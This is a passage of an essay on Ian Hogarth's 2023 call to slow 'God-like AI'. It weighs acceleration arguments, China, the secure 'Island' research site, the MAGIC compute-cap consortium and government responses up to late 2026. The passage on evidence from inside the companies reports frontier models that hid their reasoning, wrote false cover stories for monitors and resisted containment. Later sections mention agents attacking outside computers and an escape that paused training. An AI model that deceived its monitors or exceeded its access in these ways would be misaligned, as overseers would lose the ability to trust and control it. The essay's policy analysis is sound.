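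OpenAI proposed shared limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities, which could be loosened as safety methods improved. It suggested using perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, as the measure, which Pachocki had put forward a week earlier, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. But the company did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a laboratory that broke it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that the commercial race was harmful but asked why the industry should police itself, given that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public. Both the gap in OpenAI's plan and Karpf's objection support Hogarth's conclusion that governments have to set the rules.

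### The case for going faster

The best-known attacks on slowing down do not seem to have been replies to Hogarth. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had mocked the pause letter before the essay appeared, comparing it to the Catholic Church calling for a moratorium on the printing press in 1440. Hogarth mentions "doomers", LeCun's word for people who share Hogarth's fears. LeCun argued more seriously that the language models of the day lacked basic parts of intelligence, such as planning and an understanding of the physical world, so rules for superintelligence were premature. That doubt was reasonable in 2023 but is much harder to hold now that models carry out long projects by themselves.

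In April 2023 Byrne Hobart and Tobias Huber published *Against Safetyism*, which argued that an excessive fear of technology is itself dangerous. They thought exaggerated caution had already held back nuclear power, and that a stagnant society would be less able to deal with threats. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen followed in June with *Why AI Will Save the World*. He considered the idea that AI would want to kill people a category error, because AI is mathematics and code that people own and control. He divided the supporters of regulation into "Baptists", who sincerely believe in the danger, and "bootleggers", who would profit from the rules. Hogarth, who was both worried and a shareholder, could fit either group. Andreessen also complained that those who believed in the danger offered no testable hypothesis and couldn't say what would prove them wrong.

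Russell's ocean machine kills people without wanting to, so the harm caused by delay is the better objection. Suppose a year's delay postpones cures that would have saved ten million lives. Counting only the roughly eight billion people alive now, the delay is worth it if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than one in 800. That is a small reduction to someone who puts the danger at 10 per cent. But if researchers learn nothing during the year, the ten million people die and the risk stays the same.

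Amodei, who now wants to slow down, makes this point against the pause letter. He writes that a pause "made little sense" in 2023 because researchers could not learn much about dangerous models from the weak ones that existed then. Trying to do so was like learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. He thinks an extra year or two would be valuable today because current models misbehave in ways that researchers can study.

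That is a strong argument against a long halt in 2023, and Hogarth has no ready answer to it, since he wanted time mainly "to make these systems safe". But time is useful for building institutions as well as for research. The employees who signed the July 2026 statement complained that the world still lacked the "technical and governance tools" to pace AI. Governments could have begun work on inspection and shared standards in 2023, however primitive the models were.

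### China

Andreessen thought the greatest risk was that China would win global dominance in AI. Hogarth had heard the same worry from American and European researchers but doubted it. He argued that the Chinese Communist Party would be unlikely to let a company build something more powerful than Xi Jinping, and that sanctions kept China from getting the best Nvidia chips. He concluded that China was "not likely in a position to race ahead of DeepMind or OpenAI".

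This has held up as a forecast. In late 2026 the strongest public models are American, and the best Chinese ones are some months behind. But Chinese companies make the best models that anyone can download, so they are closer than a reader of the essay would have expected. A lead of a few months is shorter than the year or two that Amodei hopes to gain. If American companies alone slowed down by that much, China would probably catch up unless the shortage of chips stopped it. Amodei's plan therefore ends with trying to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments, though he admits that their compliance would be hard to verify.

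Hogarth's point about the Party is also weaker than it looks, because a government that won't let a private company control AGI might still build it itself. But if he is right that the Party fears instability, that fear might also make it willing to negotiate.

### Evidence from inside the companies

Some of what Andreessen considered untestable in 2023 has since been measured. METR is an independent non-profit that evaluates AI models and grew out of the team that ran the TaskRabbit test. From August to October 2026, it studied whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to help from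 AI.

METR's estimate of the speed-up is very uncertain. It ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other laboratories' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Two weeks later METR published a wider update on public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models were still weaker where success depends on judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful.

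Whether this leads to the runaway self-improvement in Hogarth's last paragraph depends on a loop that *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) breaks into three stages: better models supply more research labour, the labour adds to the total research effort, and the effort produces better models. An intelligence explosion requires the loop to keep accelerating even if the supply of chips stays fixed. Davidson found the first stage much stronger than he had thought. He was more cautious about the second. Research had doubled in speed without running short of compute for experiments, which refutes the strictest sceptics, but a shortage could still appear later. He now expects AI to automate AI research sooner, but still considers an intelligence explosion "far from inevitable".

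In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of July 2026 was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

The newest evidence on alignment again comes from unnamed people. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They said the strongest internal models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in tests. Some models hid their reasoning or wrote a false "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought researchers could fix this, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that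 could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if that put it at a disadvantage.

These sources have the same weakness as Hogarth's dinner guest, since worried employees are more likely to talk to a reporter than contented ones. But there are many more of them, and they describe how existing systems behave, while the guest was guessing about a future one. The third premise is therefore considerably better supported than it was in 2023. The companies still hold the best evidence on it, as METR's redactions show. Mowshowitz has endorsed the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full report, which is similar to the hearings under oath that Hogarth recommended.

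## The Island: one secure site for the most dangerous research

Hogarth imagined an "Island" where experts could go on trying to build God-like AI in a highly secure, air-gapped facility, whose computers have no connection to any outside network. Every other attempt to build God-like AI would be illegal. A system could leave the Island and go on sale only when it was "provably safe".

Hogarth called the Island a thought experiment and admitted that it might sound like *Jurassic Park*. He didn't say where the site would be, who would run it or who would stop people from doing the same research elsewhere. He also wanted a practical plan to turn the leading companies into an organisation like CERN, so it is reasonable to ask whether anything like the Island could work, though it would be unfair to read it as a draft treaty.

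### Viruses, drugs and particle physics

Hogarth took the idea of two sets of rules from biology. In gain-of-function research, scientists give a virus new abilities, such as spreading more easily, often to learn how a pandemic might start. Drug companies test a new medicine on larger and larger groups of people until a regulator decides whether they may sell it. Doctors can stop prescribing a drug that harms the people who take it, but nobody can recall an escaped virus, because it copies itself. Hogarth wanted governments to treat God-like AI like the virus and narrowly useful AI like the drug.

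The comparison with biology explains well why one technology might need two regimes, but it is a weaker precedent than Hogarth suggests. He writes that gain-of-function work is subject to "strict international regulation", but most of the rules are national, and biology has no single secure site like the Island either. The American moratorium that began in 2014 withheld federal money from certain experiments on flu, SARS and MERS for three years, but it did not make them a crime or bind other countries.

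Hogarth cited CERN as a precedent for taking the profit motive out of "potentially dangerous research" and giving the work to an intergovernmental body. European governments founded it in 1954 to share the cost of machines that none of them could easily afford alone, and to stop their physicists leaving for America. Their research had hardly any profit motive to remove. CERN's convention also requires it to make its results public, but an air-gapped site would have to keep its most important results secret. Nor does CERN's existence prevent other laboratories from doing the same research. Fermilab, near Chicago, competed with it to find the Higgs boson until 2011. CERN shows that some two dozen governments can run an expensive laboratory together for decades, but not that they would agree to ban all other laboratories from doing the same work.

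### The nearer steps

None of Hogarth's more immediate proposals requires an Island. He asked governments to hold hearings where AI leaders would say under oath when they expected God-like AI and hand over a complete record of the security problems found in testing. Independent experts would cross-examine them. Less than five weeks later, Altman testified under oath to a US Senate subcommittee alongside Gary Marcus. The hearing was milder than Hogarth had in mind. Altman talked about his fears and proposed a licensing agency, but the senators did not get a complete record of the tests.

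Hogarth also asked employees to put the same questions to their own leaders. He urged the laboratories to merge, citing the willingness to "merge and assist" in OpenAI's charter. That phrase is a nickname for a clause in which OpenAI promised only to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that came close to AGI before it did. In April 2023 OpenAI was generally thought to be ahead, so the clause gave it no reason to act.

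Hogarth's most urgent proposal was for governments to regulate access to chips. The laboratories were waiting for new hardware to train their next models, and he thought this gave governments "a window through 2023" to take control. Governments mostly did not act in that time. In October 2023 the United States tightened its limits on selling advanced chips to China, and President Biden ordered companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. Neither measure restricted American laboratories' access to chips, and President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

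### Would the design work?

The exit rule is the strangest part of the proposal because, on Hogarth's own account, nothing could leave the Island for the foreseeable future. Engineers can prove that a program meets a written specification, but there is no agreed specification of "safe" for a system that might do almost anything. Researchers have proved only narrow facts about small networks, for example that a slight change to a picture won't change the label. Manhattan Project physicists calculated that a nuclear explosion wouldn't ignite the atmosphere, and Hogarth argued that nobody could do a comparable calculation for a language model. The rule therefore amounts to an indefinite ban with an exemption for research. A cautious government might want that, but Hogarth presents the rule as a way to bring systems to market.

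Drug regulators approve medicines with known side effects if the benefits are large enough, rather than asking for proof of safety. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had left OpenAI, suggested something closer to this in his own plan for a shared laboratory. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, he wanted experts, governments and the public to discuss what risk they would accept, such as a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe, before anyone moved to the next level of capability. A system could at least meet a limit like this, though nobody can yet measure whether its chance of causing a catastrophe is that low.

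An air gap also wouldn't stop ideas from getting out. The Island is meant to produce useful knowledge, and researchers would take that knowledge with them when they left. Russell's ocean machine could have done its damage from an air-gapped computer if people had acted on its answer. Any real Island would need rules for checking ideas as well as software.

The Island would also require a law for everyone outside it. Lawmakers can't ban God-like AI by describing it, because no such system exists to describe, and a company could always say it was only building a better chatbot. They would need a criterion they can measure before a system is built. Most later proposals use training compute, though it is an imperfect measure.

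The last problem is that whoever controlled the Island would control the world's only God-like AI. CERN's member states each have one vote on its council, and the arrangement is peaceful partly because discovering a new particle doesn't give any country military power. Hogarth is concerned about democratic oversight, but his Island would have fewer decision-makers than the race, and he doesn't say how the rest of the world would oversee them.

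### Thornhill, Kattel, O'Connor and Thierer

The columnist John Thornhill, in *Keeping ultra-intelligent machines docile is the challenge of our age*, called the proposed CERN-like agency "a smart idea", but found it hard to imagine how anyone could create it quickly. He also thought it "madness" to rely on profit-driven companies alone to protect society's interests. Rainer Kattel's post on upcarta likewise praised the case for a "CERN for AI". Both men endorsed the laboratory without mentioning the ban. The laboratory is the easier half of the plan to like, but it wouldn't end the race by itself, because companies could keep competing with the new agency and with each other.

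Sarah O'Connor objected that the idea was geopolitically naive. Her objection is strongest against the ban, since a country that stays out gains most when everyone else stops. Hogarth's reasons for thinking China would not race ahead do little to answer it, because they concern a China trying to overtake American companies that are still working at full speed.

In June 2023 Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, made a general case against controlling AI through a global authority in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*. He argued that most countries would refuse to give up abilities their adversaries were developing, and that some would sign an agreement and then cheat. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly developed such weapons on a massive scale. More than 30 countries,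 including the United States, China and Russia, stayed out of the 1997 treaty against land mines. Even routine monitoring sometimes fails, as when inspectors reported in early 2023 that about 2.5 tons of uranium had gone missing in Libya.

Governments were also promoting AI rather than slowing it down. In the month of the pause letter, Britain published an AI policy meant to "turbocharge growth". Around the same time, it announced £900 million for computing, including a supercomputer able to run large AI models.

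Thierer feared that a global authority, to succeed, would have to watch research everywhere in real time, which could lead to highly repressive controls on communication and movement. If it failed, he feared countries might turn to sabotage. His example is Stuxnet, a computer virus probably made by the United States and Israel, which damaged Iran's uranium plant and then infected many systems outside Iran. He preferred constant dialogue between governments and developers, along with informal standards like those that keep the internet running.

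His historical warning is fair, but the Soviet case is an imperfect comparison for AI. The Biological Weapons Convention had no real means of enforcement, and a small laboratory is easy to hide. Training a frontier model, by contrast, takes tens of thousands of scarce chips and a lot of electricity. Thierer replies that people can do AI research at home on ordinary hardware. That is true of small models but has never been true of the largest ones. Inspectors would have a decent chance of finding a secret Island, at least while building one remained expensive.

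### MAGIC

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) supplied many of the details that Hogarth had left out in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, where they cite his essay among the calls for global oversight. Andrea Miotti worked at Conjecture, one of the companies Hogarth had invested in, so this isn't quite an outsider's endorsement. MAGIC would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Everywhere else, a moratorium would cover training runs above a compute threshold, which they suggested setting at 10²⁴ FLOP.

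Cloud companies, which rent out most of the computers used for training, would have to block larger runs. Member states would check one another's enforcement, track advanced chips in a directory and refuse to export them to countries that stayed out or broke the rules. Inside the site, scientists would work in separate compartments under background checks and "lifestyle monitoring". They could go to prison for leaking secrets and could not take similar jobs after leaving. The authors suggested Singapore as a location because it has good relations with America and China.

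Hausenloy and colleagues also address the exit problem. MAGIC would begin with models about as capable as GPT-4 and try to build equally capable ones that were provably safe. It would slowly move on to more capable models only after it had succeeded. If it had no proof, it would "stop building and wait" for a breakthrough. Hausenloy and colleagues admit that they lack substantial evidence that safer designs exist. As part of their case that such designs are possible, they point out that humans are general intelligences and have not yet wiped themselves out.

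The compute cap improves on a ban on "God-like AI" because it is precise, but it was strict from the start and would have become outdated quickly. GPT-4 had already used about twenty times the limit, by Epoch's estimate. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model trained with roughly 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and put the cost of the chip time at $5.6 million. At that rate, anyone with about $2 million could have reached the limit. In 2023 the researcher Lennart Heim had estimated that fewer than 100 organisations, and probably about 30, could gather enough compute for a state-of-the-art model. The authors foresaw that more efficient methods would weaken the cap and proposed lowering it over time. But a lower cap means monitoring more people, so Thierer's fear of surveillance becomes more realistic as AI gets cheaper.

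To attract members, MAGIC would share its benefits among all of them, starting with scientific tools like AlphaFold and perhaps medical breakthroughs. Poorer countries would gain a say in a technology that a few American companies otherwise control. However, *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* concedes that broad membership conflicts with security, and it would let many countries join the moratorium but few take part in the most advanced research. It also leaves political feasibility aside, beyond suggesting that the United States and a small group of other countries might begin with national bans, so O'Connor's objection remains unanswered.

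Two related proposals went further towards law. In *Taking control* (2023), Miotti and Akash Wasil also gave MAGIC the job of preventing others from building advanced AI illegally, so one body would both do the research and enforce the law. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) contained draft treaty text for the moratorium.

### A CERN for AI without the ban

Later plans kept the name CERN but mostly dropped the monopoly. *Building CERN for AI* (2025), from the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, is a blueprint for a European laboratory that would cost €30–35 billion over its first three years. EU countries would join first, along with partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. The laboratory would work closely with private companies and earn money by licensing its technology.

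This laboratory would be much easier to set up than the Island, and it is much closer to the real CERN. It would probably produce useful research on making AI reliable. But CFG also wants it to make Europe more competitive and eventually to be able to push forward the most advanced systems. It would add a well-funded competitor to the race that Hogarth wanted to end.

Brundage's plan was meant to get the safety benefits of a monopoly without starting with a ban. Companies and countries would first build chips and data centres that were secure against theft, then work together on safety, and only after that pool their efforts to make AI more capable. Nobody would have to take a large risk at once. One company might commit 1 per cent of its compute, a second would match it, and the first would go to 3 per cent. In time the project would be so far ahead that it could pause to solve a safety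 problem without being overtaken. Outsiders could legally compete with it at first, though later this "may or may not be illegal".

Hogarth thinks a badly designed Island could concentrate power further, so he would separate the site that houses the AI from the people who make decisions about it. Important decisions would need wide approval, and people chosen at random, as for a jury, might make some of them. He also discusses the comparison with the Baruch Plan, a failed American proposal of 1946 to put nuclear energy under international control. He argues that AI may turn out differently because private companies created it instead of armies, and because one Dutch company, ASML, is the only supplier of a machine essential for making the best chips.

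The weakness of Brundage's plan is that the project must gain a lead before it can pause. Until it is far ahead, it has the same reason to hurry as any company, and afterwards the strongest outsider still limits how long it can wait. Hogarth's ban would solve this problem if everyone obeyed it.

### Resilience instead of control

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject nonproliferation, their term for any policy that limits how many people can obtain powerful AI. The Island is the extreme case, since it would confine the most dangerous research to one site. They argue that enforcement would have to become increasingly draconian, because the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and the cost keeps falling. They also argue that a single chokepoint is fragile, because a society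 that relies on restricting access has little else to protect it if a model leaks or a safety technique fails.

They would rather invest in resilience, the ability to limit harm and recover from it. This includes early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and better defences for hospitals and power grids. Laboratories that make DNA to order could screen their orders more carefully, which would help against bioterrorism whether or not the attackers used AI.

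The two sides disagree partly about chips. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a later essay by Kapoor and Narayanan for the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that AI has no physical bottleneck like enriched uranium and that restrictions might gain only a few months. Brundage's point about ASML suggests that they overstate this, because scarce chipmaking machines can slow down whoever wants to reach a new level of AI first, even if others later reach it more cheaply. A few months' delay makes little difference to the spread of hacking tools, but it could matter a good deal if researchers were about to build something they could not control.

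Resilience also works only if someone survives to recover. Narayanan and Kapoor consider catastrophic misalignment speculative, and expect a machine without common sense to fail in unimportant jobs before anyone trusts it with important ones. The OpenAI agents that attacked outside computers in 2026 are a problem for this view, because they had enough access to do harm before anyone had found the fault. Still, most resilience measures would be worth having even without an Island. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that governments have done too little about them, so their alternative also depends on political will that has been missing.

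### What governments did

Hogarth predicted that the race would continue and that it would "likely take a major misuse event — a catastrophe" to wake the public and governments. Two months later, without such a catastrophe, the British government made him chair of its new taskforce, which had £100 million in initial funding. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and the AI Security Institute in 2025. The institute tests the companies' models but does not build frontier models of its own, so it is closer to Hogarth's request for evidence about what laboratories know than to his Island.

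The American government acted later, on 29 September 2026, when President Trump and leading companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that the administration now uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI, although the legal definition has not changed.

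In November António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, called on countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). He had already backed an international AI agency in 2023, modelled on the one that inspects nuclear sites, according to *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*.

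Hogarth was therefore too pessimistic about whether governments would notice. The accord followed frightening incidents, including the escape that led OpenAI to pause training in August, but these were accidents in the companies' own work, not the misuse he expected. Similarly, the American moratorium on virus experiments in 2014 came after government laboratories mishandled anthrax and flu samples, although nobody became ill. Near misses can evidently lead to audits and even a temporary halt. No government has tried to outlaw private work on God-like AI, so it is still unknown whether anything short of a catastrophe could persuade one to do so.
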